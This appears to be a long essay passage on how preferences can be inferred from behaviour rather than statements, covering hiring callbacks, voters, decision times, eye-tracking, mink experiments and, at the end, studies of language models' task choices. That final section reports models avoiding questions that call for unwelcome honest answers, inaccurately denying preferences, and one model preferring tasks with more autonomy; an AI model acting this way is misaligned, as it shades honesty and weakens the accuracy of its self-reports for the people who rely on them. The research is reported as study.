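Experimenters can assign a characteristic at random so that its effect isn't confused with the effect of something else. The sociologist Devah Pager did this in Milwaukee, where she sent pairs of young men to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers. The men in each pair were of the same race and had similar qualifications, and a random draw decided which would present a criminal record. Several months later, interviewers telephoned the same employers and asked how likely they would be to hire a comparable applicant who had served 12 months for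 a drug felony.

Pager and Lincoln Quillian published the comparison in 2005. According to Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim*, over six in ten employers said they were at least somewhat likely to hire someone with a criminal record, but only 17 percent of the white applicants with a record and 5 percent of the black applicants with a record had received a callback.

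These figures make employers look more inconsistent than they were, because employers don't call back most applicants of any kind. Brauer, Day and Hammond, in *Do Employers "Walk the Talk" After All?*, report that among applicants without a criminal record, employers called back 34 percent of white men and 14 percent of black men. Suppose the 62 percent of employers who said they were likely to hire an ex-offender ignored criminal records, and the rest never called back an applicant who had one. About 21 percent of the white applicants with a record and 9 percent of the black ones would have received a call. The actual rates were only about 4 points lower.

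"Somewhat likely to hire" is also a weaker claim than "a record makes no difference to me". The experiment does show that records made a difference to employers as a group, who called back about 23 percent of applicants without a record and 10 percent of those with one.

Pager and Quillian also checked whether the employers who said they were willing to hire an applicant with a record were the ones who had called one back. For the 156 employers with both survey answers and callback data, the published figures imply that 7 of the 96 willing employers and 4 of the 60 unwilling ones had called, or about 7 percent of each group. Other researchers have often cited the result as evidence that what people say in surveys doesn't predict what they do.

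Brauer and colleagues show that 11 call-backs are too few to support that conclusion. They calculated that a study like this would have a 22 to 66 percent chance of detecting a link as strong as those usually found between attitudes and behaviour, depending on how the analyst grouped the survey answers. The data are compatible with no link, but also with willing employers having nearly four times the odds of calling back.

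### When words are harsher than deeds

From 1930 to 1932, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. Of the 251 hotels, auto camps and restaurants they visited, only one refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask whether each place would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 92 percent said they would not.

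The visits alone don't show that the owners didn't care whether a guest was Chinese, because an owner could have cared and still served the couple to earn the money or avoid a scene. Such an owner would be like the broad Mara, who likes quiet but won't pay 60 euros extra for it.

The letter and the visits also differed in ways that could explain some of the gap. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two people travelling with a white American. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the visitors. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have often misinterpreted LaPiere's study as showing a gap between attitudes and behaviour. They treat a true attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and say the gap was between that tendency and what a questionnaire measures.

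LaPiere's result is a reason not to correct everyone's statements in the same direction. If Mara's friend always assumed that people care more than they say, he would have misjudged many of these owners' willingness to serve the couple.

### Independents who vote like partisans

A record 45 percent of American adults called themselves political independents in 2025, according to Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026). Most of them named a party when interviewers asked which one they leaned towards. The 45 percent consisted of 20 percent who leaned Democratic, 15 percent who leaned Republican and 10 percent who leaned neither way.

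Independents who lean toward a party usually vote for its candidate. Hartig, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition*, surveyed people whose turnout they could confirm from official records. Ninety-five percent of Republicans voted for Donald Trump, and 95 percent of Democrats voted for Kamala Harris. Including leaners lowered these figures only to 92 and 94 percent. Among leaners alone, 87 percent of those leaning Republican voted for Trump and 91 percent of those leaning Democratic voted for Harris, according to Pew Research Center data that a pollster quotes in AlterNet's *Republican pollster corrects misconception about independent voters*.

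Independents as a whole split evenly, with 48 percent for each candidate, but most belonged to two groups with opposite and fairly firm preferences. Someone who saw only the total might wrongly think that independents had no preference between the candidates.

But people may call themselves independents because they dislike both parties, or dislike the idea of belonging to one, so the label isn't quite a claim of indifference. Pew Research Center has found that dislike of one party explains which way independents lean better than attraction to the other does.

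The evidence about conduct is also weaker here than in the dating studies. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so Hartig and colleagues relied on what voters told them. Some people may say they lean Democratic because they have decided to vote for a Democrat this time. Gallup found that from 2024 to 2025 the share of adults who leaned Republican fell by three points, while the share who leaned Democratic rose by three. It also describes independents as having weaker attachments to either party. Reilly and Salit, in *In 2024, independent voters grew their share of the vote*, argue that independents do vote differently from partisans.

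Some independents really don't lean toward either party. Pew Research Center's *Party affiliation* reports that they made up 8 percent of adults in a 2023 survey, and that polls find somewhat more of them when "no lean" is a printed answer. Non-leaners are less interested in politics than leaners and partisans, and much less likely to vote.

Asking the follow-up question, which way someone leans, takes a few seconds and reveals most of the preference that "independent" leaves out. The question is useful outside politics too. Mara's friend could ask, "If you had to lean one way, would it be towards the quiet flat?" He should also let her answer "neither", so that his question doesn't create a preference she didn't have.

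### Undecided people

In *Automatic Mental Associations Predict Future Choices of Undecided Decision-Makers*, Galdi, Arcuri and Gawronski (2008) tested whether people who called themselves undecided already had an inclination they hadn't reported. They interviewed 129 residents of Vicenza, Italy, about the planned enlargement of a US military base there. Participants stated their beliefs about the plan and their choice for or against it, then did a fast sorting task that measured how readily they associated the base with good or bad things. They answered the same questions and repeated the task a week later.

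Galdi and colleagues report that stated beliefs predicted the later choices of the 96 people who had already decided, while automatic associations predicted those of the 33 who were undecided. Bertram Gawronski told Science News, in *Undecided voters not so undecided*, that people have sometimes "already made up their minds, even though they do not know it yet."

The results have another possible explanation. A vaguely bad feeling about the base might lead someone who is still undecided to notice more arguments against it during the week and then decide based on those arguments.

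The sample is also small. With 33 people, even a correlation of 0.4 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.65. Later studies of real elections in two countries didn't find the same pattern. Among both undecided and decided voters, people's stated views of the parties or candidates predicted their votes better than automatic associations did. If Mara says she can't decide about the garden and the view, her friend will probably do better to ask what she likes about each than to time her reactions to pictures of them.

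### Inclinations a person disowns

Suppose a woman sincerely tells a dating site that race doesn't matter to her, then sees a record of her clicks and wishes she had chosen differently. It isn't obvious whether she has a racial preference.

Sechrest (2010), in *Not all attitudes are created equal*, a commentary on LaPiere, would support saying that she has the preference her clicks show. Sechrest argues that we infer attitudes only from behaviour, so it makes no sense to worry that the two don't match. Dockery and Bedeian's definition of an attitude as a tendency to act leads to the same conclusion. This view is useful for predicting what she will do next. It also takes account of the men she passes over, who lose the chance to meet her whether or not she approves of her own clicks.

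Others would say that a preference is a judgement about which option is better, and that she doesn't judge men of her own race to be better partners. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A smoker trying to quit wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't. On this view, her clicks are more like the planning errors that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they are misleading evidence of what she values even though they show how she chooses.

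The difficulty with the second view is that people can disown any preference that embarrasses them. One check is whether she acts on her disapproval when doing so is easy, for example by accepting an offer from the site to hide photos until she has read the profile. Declining would suggest that the inclination isn't unwelcome, although she might have other reasons to want to see a photo. Similarly, an employer who says that criminal records don't matter could leave the question off the application form.

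The definition of a null attribute doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it refers to the agent's ranking, and this woman has one ranking that fits her clicks and another that she would defend. An observer has to say which one the claim is about. Suppose Mara thinks that minding noise is fussy and wishes she didn't, but keeps choosing quiet flats. Her friend should expect her to choose another quiet one. If he is picking a flat for her, he should ask which ranking to follow, and perhaps remind her that noise can still disturb her sleep even if she thinks she shouldn't mind it.

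### From a group to one person

A group's figure can't show whose statements were false, as with the rail travellers who said they had ignored wifi. The ratio was 2.2 for white women in the political middle who stated no racial preference. All of them might have had the same mild inclination towards their own race. But the ratio could also be about 2.2 if 55 percent of them never clicked on anyone of another race and the other 45 percent ignored race completely, in which case nearly half of the statements would be true.

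An observer would need a long record of one woman's clicks to tell whether race affects them. Suppose half of the men she sees are of her own race. If race makes no difference to her, about 50 percent of her clicks will be on those men, compared with 69 percent if she is 2.2 times as likely to click on a man of her own race as on another man. It takes about 75 clicks to distinguish these cases with at most a one in twenty chance of error either way. The observer would still have to work out whether the cause was a preference, a belief about who would reply, or something associated with race.

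Individual preferences are easier to infer from political leanings, since the party a leaner names predicts their vote about nine times in ten. They are much harder to infer in hiring. Pager and Western (2012), in *Identifying Discrimination at Work*, point out that rejected applicants must document discrimination before the law can protect them, but often can't tell that it has happened. Field experiments help because they show how employers treat comparable applicants.

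Even a matched pair of applicants, one with a record and one without, reveals little about one employer. If employers who disregard records call back each applicant independently 23 percent of the time, they will call back only the applicant without a record in about 18 percent of cases. Employers who never call back anyone with a record, but treat other applicants the same way, will do so in 23 percent. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.3. It would be higher if employers who disregard records tended to call back both applicants or neither, but an observer would usually still need to send the same employer several more pairs to be confident.

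## Decision time, gaze and effort

Clicks, callbacks and leases show what someone picked. An observer who is present for the choice can sometimes also record how long the person took, what they looked at and how much effort they made. If Mara takes the cheaper flat within a second, without reading the rest of the listing, her friend learns something beyond which flat she chose, although it isn't obvious what.

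### Why close choices take longer

Psychologists often model a choice between two options as an accumulation of evidence. For Mara choosing between flats A and B, the model works like this:

1. She keeps a running tally, which starts at zero.
2. From moment to moment, she gets an impression of which flat is better. The impressions are unreliable, but on average they favour the flat she values more, and the bigger the gap in value, the more strongly they favour it.
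3. Each impression moves the tally up if it favours A and down if it favours B.
4. When the tally reaches an upper limit she takes A, and when it reaches a lower limit she takes B.

If one flat is much better, the tally soon reaches a limit. If the flats are nearly equal, it drifts back and forth, so Mara takes longer and is more likely to choose the flat she likes less.

In the simplest version, the chance of each choice follows the error model used earlier for Mara. The average decision time, as a share of the time for an exact tie, is

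tanh(d/2) ÷ (d/2)

where d is the difference in value between the flats and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. A preference worth 200 euros (d = 2) makes the average decision 24 percent shorter than a tie, but one worth 20 euros makes it only 0.3 percent shorter. Timing is therefore a poor way to tell a slight preference from none.

### Inferring preferences from response times

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested how much an observer can learn from decision times. In four experiments with 171 participants in total, people accepted or refused gambles, chose between money now and more money later, or divided money with a stranger. In each experiment, people decided most slowly when their other answers implied that they valued the options about equally.

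In one experiment, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept a gamble with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who refused, those who took longer to decide tended to be less averse to losses in the rest of the experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

Konovalov and Krajbich also selected questions that most people answered the same way, and kept only the people who gave the popular answer. For the largest sets of such questions, the correlation between these people's decision times and the preferences they showed in the whole experiment was between 0.50 and 0.84.

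This could help Mara's friend when every quiet flat is far too expensive. If the quiet flat costs 200 euros more, both the narrow and the broad Mara usually take the noisy one, but the choice is closer for the broad Mara. If an exact tie takes ten seconds, the narrow Mara takes 7.6 seconds on average and the broad Mara 8.3. But individual times vary so much that, going by her average time, he would need about 900 such choices to tell the two apart with at most a one in twenty chance of mistaking either for the other, even if he knew how fast she generally decides. That is over three times as many as he needed when he offered quiet at 20 euros extra and counted how often she took it.

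An observer can estimate preferences from decision times without seeing the choices. Konovalov and Krajbich took the slowest tenth of each person's decisions, worked out what preference would make each of those decisions a tie, and averaged the results. These estimates had correlations of between 0.44 and 0.71 with estimates from the choices. If Mara hesitates longest when quiet costs about 40 euros extra, by this method quiet is worth about 40 euros to her. The method can't return a value of zero unless some of the questions offer quiet at no extra cost or at a discount.

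Most of these decisions were quick, averaging one to three seconds, and Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the results may not extend to slower, more complex ones, such as choosing a home. A long pause might also mean careful thought. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) likewise treat response times as a useful but often noisy and confounded sign of preference strength in *ResponseRank*, a method for training machine-learning systems on people's choices.

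### When times settle what choices cannot

Without an assumption about how a person's mood varies, we can't tell from how often she chooses an option whether she values it more on average. Suppose Mara chooses between the garden flat and the view flat on many different days, and takes the view flat 60% of the time. Perhaps the view flat seemed worth 10 euros more to her on those days, and the garden flat seemed worth 100 euros more on the other 40%. On average, she then values the garden flat 34 euros more, although she chooses it less often.

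Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, proved that response times can replace that assumption. Let p(A) be the share of all choices in which Mara takes A, and F(A, t) the share of those choices that she makes within time t. She values A at least as much as B on average if, for every t,

p(A) × F(A, t) ≥ p(B) × F(B, t)

In words, whatever deadline the observer picks, she has taken A within it at least as often as B.

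The proof relies on people choosing faster when one option seems further ahead. Within a given deadline, they then choose A when it seems better by at least some margin, and B when it seems better by at least the same margin. If they choose A more often than B within every deadline, A is also ahead more often at every margin, and adding up the differences in frequency over all margins gives the average difference in value. In the example, whenever she chooses the garden flat, she does so quickly, because 100 euros is a wide margin. The view flat therefore fails the test at short deadlines, although she chooses it more often overall.

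The condition is only sufficient, so a record that fails it may not reveal which option the person prefers. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that the standard random-utility models in economics and the standard accumulation models in psychology always generate data that satisfy it. If the errors are symmetric, decision times can also reveal preferences between options the person has never chosen between.

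If the two sides are equal at every deadline, the average values are equal too, so in principle the theorem can identify indifference. It can't identify indecision, because it assumes that each flat has an average value for Mara.

### Quick answers from people who don't care

The accumulation model describes someone who is trying to find the better option. If two flats differ only in noise and noise doesn't matter to Mara, she has nothing to work out and may take the first one on the list as quickly as someone with a strong preference would. Konovalov and Krajbich found that long decision times occurred almost only when the options were nearly tied, but short times occurred at every strength of preference, so a quick choice alone is weak evidence of how strong a preference is.

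This is a particular problem for testing a claim like Mara's. If quiet is worth nothing to her, flats with the same rent and commute are exactly tied, and she is most likely to choose between them without thinking. An observer who relied on her slowest decisions might miss these ties.

Her friend could ask again later with the flats in the opposite order, then make the flat she turned down a euro cheaper. The table shows what he might see.

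| Mara's state | First choice | Same pair in the opposite order | Rejected flat a euro cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | fast | same flat | same flat |
| Doesn't care and doesn't compare | fast | either flat, or the first one again | the cheaper flat |
| Slight preference, hard to work out | slow | often the other flat | either flat |
| Can't rank them | slow | either flat | either flat |

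The discount separates the two kinds of fast choice. It works less well for slow choices, for which he would need the full small-improvement test, with a way for Mara to say she has no preference.

Slow choices are less stable, which is one reason repeating a question is informative. In the gambling experiment where people answered every question twice, Konovalov and Krajbich found that choices people later reversed had taken 2.36 seconds, while those they repeated had taken 1.4 seconds. In the experiment on waiting for money, the figures were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

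### What people look at

Response times show how long Mara spent on a pair of flats but not which attributes she was considering. An eye-tracker can record where she looked. The eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, about 2 percent of the visual field, so a person reading a table keeps moving their gaze. The pauses between movements, called fixations, usually last 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

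In *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2013) tracked the eye movements of 40 people aged 18 to 25. Each made 12 hypothetical choices among three baskets of food. The baskets differed in price and in their red, amber or green labels for salt, sugar, fat and saturates. Afterwards, participants said which attributes they had ignored.

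People's answers about which attributes they had considered had little to do with where they had looked. Those who said they had ignored price gave it 12 percent of their fixations, compared with 16 or 17 percent among those who said they had considered it. The same comparison for fat showed almost no difference. One person never looked at a price, yet named price as one of only two attributes they had considered. Four people spent a larger share of their time than average looking at sugar, then said they had ignored it.

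Balcombe and colleagues classed someone as visually ignoring an attribute if they fixated on it fewer than twice in more than half of the choices. Only six people met this standard for any attribute. People who said they had ignored an attribute gave it an estimated 65 percent of the weight that others gave it, compared with 38 percent for people who had visually ignored it.

The second figure may be consistent with no weight at all, because the model allowed only values between 0 and 100 percent, so even complete indifference would have produced an estimate above zero. When Balcombe and colleagues set the weights of the barely viewed attributes to exactly zero, the model fitted almost as well as when they estimated them. Setting weights to zero for attributes that people said they had ignored made the fit far worse than disregarding the statements. In the British rail survey, by contrast,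 believing the statements was better than disregarding them. Using both gaze and statements gave the best fit, so each carried some information that the other lacked.

A larger study cast more doubt on gaze as evidence. In *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017) had 81 American coffee buyers make eight choices, each between two packets of coffee or neither. The packets differed in price and in four sustainability labels. The table gives the estimated weights of attributes when people fixated on them at least once during a choice and when they didn't.

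| Attribute | Share of choices with no fixation on it | Weight when they looked | Weight when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10% | −0.62 | −0.43 |
| USDA Organic | 30% | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Rainforest Alliance | 30% | 0.73 | 0.34* |
| Fair Trade | 28% | 0.46 | −0.03* |
| Carbon Footprint | 28% | 0.17* | −0.17* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Price and the organic label kept about 70 percent of their weight in choices where people never fixated on them. The Fair Trade label's weight was about zero when people didn't look at it. Van Loo and colleagues used six definitions of visually ignoring an attribute and estimated 30 weights for ignored attributes, 13 of which differed from zero. The weight on price differed from zero under every definition.

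### Looking and caring

Van Loo and colleagues suggest that people may recognise a familiar label or take in a price from the corner of their eye. The labels in their experiment were large and close together, which would have made this easier. Eye-tracker errors could also explain some of the result. And people sometimes know about an attribute before they look, as Mara would if she had once lived on that street.

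Someone may also fail to look because they are in a hurry. If Mara rejects every listing as soon as she sees the rent, she never reaches the line about noise, even though she might care about noise in a flat she could afford.

Looking at an attribute doesn't show that someone cares about it, either. Mara has to read that a flat is on a noisy street before she can disregard the noise, and large print may draw her eye to it. Balcombe and colleagues found that people looked at sugar almost twice as often as at saturates, yet on average gave them about the same weight. Other experiments have found a closer link between looking and caring. Jenke, Bansak and colleagues (2021) found in *Using Eye-Tracking to Understand Decision-Making in Conjoint Experiments* that people tend to look more at the attributes that seem important from their choices. Chavez, Palma and Collart (2018) found in *Using eye-tracking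 to model attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* that adding gaze data greatly improved their predictions of people's choices.

People tend to look longer at the option they end up choosing, but even a strong link between looking and choosing wouldn't show whether the looking or the decision came first. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026) re-examines experiments in which hungry people chose between snacks, and concludes that much of this looking happens after the decision, while the person is still moving to press the key. If looking at a snack multiplied its value, the last look should have predicted the choice better when both snacks were attractive, but it didn't. Looking also seems to have some influence on the choice. In *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option’s Value*, Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023) controlled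 what people looked at and found that this affected their choices, more so when they were choosing what they preferred than in a comparable perceptual task.

Mara's gaze is more useful to her friend for explaining her choice than for measuring w. If she takes the noisy flat without having looked at the line about noise, he should point the line out and ask again before concluding that noise doesn't matter to her.

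### Making animals work for access

Animals can't say what they care about, so researchers measure it in other ways. One is to put each good behind a barrier and see how hard the animal will work to reach it.

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, did this with eight male and eight female mink from farms. Each animal had a wire cage with a nest box, food and water, as is usual on farms, but with doors to seven more compartments. One contained a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five others held a second nest, a raised platform, a plastic tunnel, toys such as tennis balls, and a changing collection of unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to show how much effort the animals would make just to have more space.

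The mink had to push a door open each time they entered a compartment. The researchers increased the weight added to the doors from zero to 1.25 kilograms in six steps, and kept each weight in place for a week. Equipment recorded the visits day and night. The mink lived in these enclosures throughout, so they couldn't swim anywhere without pushing a door open.

From the visits, Mason and colleagues calculated four measures of value:

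- The reservation price is the heaviest door the animal would push to reach a good.
- Total expenditure adds up all the work it did to get there.
- Consumer surplus is the area under the curve relating visits to price, which economists use to estimate how much a buyer gains from a good.
- Price elasticity measures how quickly visits fall as the price rises. If quadrupling the weight cut visits from 20 a day to 5, the elasticity would be −1. If it cut them only to 18, the elasticity would be about −0.08, which suggests a good the animal is reluctant to give up.

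The pool came first on all four measures. The researchers then shut 14 of the mink out of the pool, the second nest, the empty compartment and their food, each for 24 hours, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 34 percent without the pool and by 50 percent without food, but didn't rise without the second nest or the empty compartment. Cortisol also rises with physical activity, and the mink that became more active without the pool had the larger increases, so it doesn't measure frustration alone.

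### What a price adds, and what the tester leaves out

If all the doors had opened freely, a mink might have wandered into every compartment out of curiosity, or because it had nothing else to do. An animal that doesn't care which compartment it is in has no reason to push a kilogram to reach one of them. The work a mink does to enter the empty compartment shows how much it values extra space and a change of scene. Only work beyond that is evidence that it wants the water or the hay.

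Effort can test people's preferences in the same way, and more convincingly than a polite answer. Mara's friend could find two flats that differ only in noise, with the noisy one around the corner and the quiet one an hour away, and see which she goes to view. If she makes the longer trip, quiet is probably worth something to her. If she doesn't, quiet may still be worth 40 euros a month to her, because a small preference may not justify a long trip, just as it may not justify a high price.

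Effort is hard to compare between individuals, since the same weight is easier for a large mink to push than for a small one. Counting visits can also mislead, because an animal faced with a heavier door to the water may come less often but stay longer, spending as much time there in total as before.

The most serious limitation for inferring narrow preferences is that the researchers chose which goods to offer. The mink preferred the pool to the other six compartments, but wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long, and no compartment could offer that. Even if the mink had worked only for food and the pool, this wouldn't have shown that they cared about nothing else, because they might have worked harder for something nobody thought to provide. A poor version of a good can also mislead, since a mink that ignores a tennis ball may want something to chew that behaves more like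 prey.

Offering a good may also create the wish for it. Vinke (2001), in *Some comments on the review of Nimon and Broom on the welfare of farmed mink*, asks whether animals bred in captivity can miss what they do not know. The mink that Mason and colleagues studied came from stock that farmers had bred for over seventy generations, and they still worked to reach the water. But these mink had used the pool for weeks before the researchers shut them out. Their stress at losing access is good evidence that mink miss a pool once they have had one, but weaker evidence about mink that have never swum. A month in a quiet flat might likewise give Mara a preference for quiet that she didn't have when she told her friend that noise made no difference to her.

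## Language models that say they have no preferences

Unlike a mink, a language model can answer when asked what it wants, and some models answer that they have no preferences. This claim is stronger than Mara's because it makes every attribute null, not just most of them. A model might also make a claim closer to Mara's, such as that it cares only about being helpful and avoiding harm.

### Trained answers and repeatable questions

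A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text. Then, in post-training, they turn it into an assistant using example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers.

Post-training can shape both what a model says about itself and which options it picks. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments described by expected return and risk, and found that all of them were averse to risk. They then trained one openly available model further to give it particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets.

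Language models are easier to test than people, though. A tester can start a new conversation for each pair, so the model can't guess the tester's purpose from earlier pairs, as Mara might. If it takes 1,100 choices to tell a slight preference from an even split, the tester can collect them. For *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues collected about 50,000 choices from 20 models in their main experiments, and running the models for the whole study cost about 800 dollars.

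If a model's internals are public, the observer may not need repeated choices. Before producing a token, the model computes a score for every possible token. Buchanan and Foster point out that the choice of token then follows the logit model, where the value of each option is its score divided by a number called the temperature. The observer can read these values directly, but has to estimate Mara's from her choices. The operator sets the temperature, so how often a model picks an option depends on this setting as well as on the scores. If a model must answer "A" or "B" and the score for A is 0.2 higher, it picks A about 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1.

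A preference can be unstable even when it is measured exactly. In the investment experiments, moving an option within the list could change its score, as could adding a third option that was worse in every respect. These changes mostly left the models' rankings intact but altered the strength of their preferences.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In each trial by Wang and colleagues, a model saw two options, named one on the first line of its answer and then had to carry it out. They ran three experiments:

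- Models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, with twice as many items in the longer one. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
- Models chose which of two questions to answer. People had posted 180 of the questions on the website Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which the researchers made by letting models write about anything they liked and having a language model invent questions that could have prompted those texts.
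- Models chose between professional tasks from nine industries. To save money, the researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, but the models had no way of knowing this when they chose.

Wang and colleagues call the results revealed preferences because the models had to do the tasks they picked. Part of the dispute is whether this gives a model a stake in the choice, since an agent that doesn't care which task it does loses nothing by picking either one.

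Many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. To correct for this, the researchers gave each option a score β and each model an order effect α. The logarithm of the odds that the model takes option i over option j is then

βᵢ − βⱼ + α if i comes first, and βᵢ − βⱼ − α if i comes second

The scores are in Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The largest order effect was 964 points, for Llama 3.3 70B on the professional tasks. That model would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times for every time it chose the second.

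Suppose a language model with this order effect prefers task A by 200 points. Without the order effect, it would choose A 76% of the time. With it, the language model chooses A almost every time A comes first and about 1% of the time when A comes second, which averages to 51%. An analyst who only shuffled the order and counted choices would miss nearly all of the preference, but the statistical model with α can recover it.

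We might also expect a large order effect from an agent that doesn't care much about the options. On the Quora-style questions, models that reasoned before answering had an average order effect of 94 points, compared with 230 for the others.

After accounting for order, Wang and colleagues found strong preferences. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by explaining concepts and troubleshooting. All 20 models avoided ethical judgements and requests for recommendations. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite category was typically over 600 points, enough for it to choose the favourite 97 times in 100. Models also tended to pick the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones.

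Two typical models' rankings of question categories had a correlation of 0.79. Their rankings of industries had a correlation of only 0.53, though professional, scientific and technical work generally came near the top and real estate near the bottom.

The researchers also estimated how individual attributes of a question affected the choice. The last column converts their averages into the chance of choosing a question with the attribute over an otherwise identical one.

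| Attribute of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| It is obscene | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Answering carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |

Wang and colleagues estimated these effects together, so the aversion to unwelcome truths is what remains after accounting for helpfulness and harm. Taken at face value, this aversion means that a model's claim to care only about helpfulness and harm would be false.

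But the models had labelled the questions, mostly on coarse scales such as low, medium and high, and they often disagreed. If the harm label captures only part of what makes a question harmful, the obscenity label may capture the rest, as distance to the station might reflect the effect of Mara's commuting time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that something correlated with their labels could explain the choices. Matched pairs of questions would be more convincing evidence.

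The evidence for a preference for leisure questions has a similar weakness. A language model wrote those questions and people wrote the others, so the models being tested may have been responding to familiar phrasing. However, the researchers had told the model that wrote the questions to imitate the untidy style of real Quora users.

### Coherence and order effects

Wang and colleagues also counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the options were shown in random order, a model that always chose the first one would produce a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options. On the Quora-style questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. More capable models also had stronger preferences.

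Some of the improvement comes from order effects, because the cycle counts don't correct for them. When the researchers left out the six models with the strongest order effects, the correlation for the questions weakened only to −0.60. For professional tasks it weakened to −0.25 among the 13 remaining models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, arguing that choices that depend on order are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring how coherent the choices are, but the questions give better evidence than the professional tasks about whether capable models have more definite preferences among tasks.

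### Developers' own tests

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the company's tests of the model, covers task preferences in its welfare section. *Task Preferences*, a summary of that part of the card, reports that Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs. Across the models tested, a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted its appeal. Mythos Preview's choices had the strongest correlation with difficulty, and it was the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more autonomy.

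Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards cover only Claude models and five attributes, the four already mentioned and urgency. As with the mink, the tester decides which preferences the agent can show, so a test limited to these five attributes could not have revealed an aversion to unwelcome truths.

### When models can answer "equal" or "depends"

A model forced to choose between two options will pick one even if it has no preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) therefore let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, compares two rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. For the stated ranking, they asked which of two values mattered more. For the other, which they call revealed, they used 3,000 written dilemmas in which the model had to choose between two actions that served different values. The dilemmas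 were hypothetical, so by the definition used for Mara both rankings show stated preferences, one in general terms and the other in concrete cases.

When models could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48 to 100 percent of the comparisons between values. Llama models still picked an action in most of the dilemmas, while some small Mistral models almost never did.

When the researchers forced a choice in both the questions about values and the dilemmas, the match between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. It improved markedly when they allowed neutral answers about values but still forced a choice in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed neutral answers in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

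Both changes make sense because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings. If a model has no view on whether privacy matters more than creativity, forcing it to pick one adds noise to its stated ranking, and leaving that pair out removes the noise. But a model that answers neutrally in 95 percent of the dilemmas leaves only 150 choices from which to rank 16 values. The low correlation is then weak evidence of whether the model acts on its stated values, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in such cases.

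The improvement gives some reason to take a model's neutral answers seriously, since the rankings matched better without the pairs it had called neutral. A more direct test would check whether the model's forced choices between those same values are evenly split. Even then, "depends" might not mean a tie or indecision, because whether privacy matters more than truthfulness does depend on the case, and a person might give the same answer. Making one of the two actions in a dilemma slightly better would help separate ties from indecision.

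Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. A few models then made choices that matched their rankings better, but many, including all the Claude models, made choices that matched them worse.

### How often models deny having preferences

In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) measured denial in 4,595 conversations with 115 models, about 40 with each. In each conversation, DeTure first asked the model what creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment". The model then responded to its own prompt and answered a survey about what its thinking had been like while writing.

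When DeTure asked models for a prompt, they denied having preferences in 11.4 percent of conversations. In the survey, they denied having experiences in 18 percent of conversations. Both rates varied greatly between models.

| Models | Denial when choosing a prompt | Denial in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
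| Llama family | near zero | near zero |

Because the rates cluster by company, DeTure suggests that they reflect company policy. DeTure also argues that models misreport when they deny having preferences, because they go on to choose prompts. In a check of 469 prompts from such models, about 78 percent were usable.

This is weak evidence of preference. DeTure had asked for a prompt, and an assistant with no preferences would also supply one, just as Mara would name a flat if her friend insisted. Recurring themes would be better evidence, and DeTure found several, such as thresholds, archives and impossible buildings, in a sample of 100 prompts from conversations that began with a denial. But the sample mixed different models, and DeTure didn't compare it with prompts the models would suggest for somebody else's enjoyment. If those had the same themes, the themes would be evidence of how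 the models write, but not of what they would rather write.

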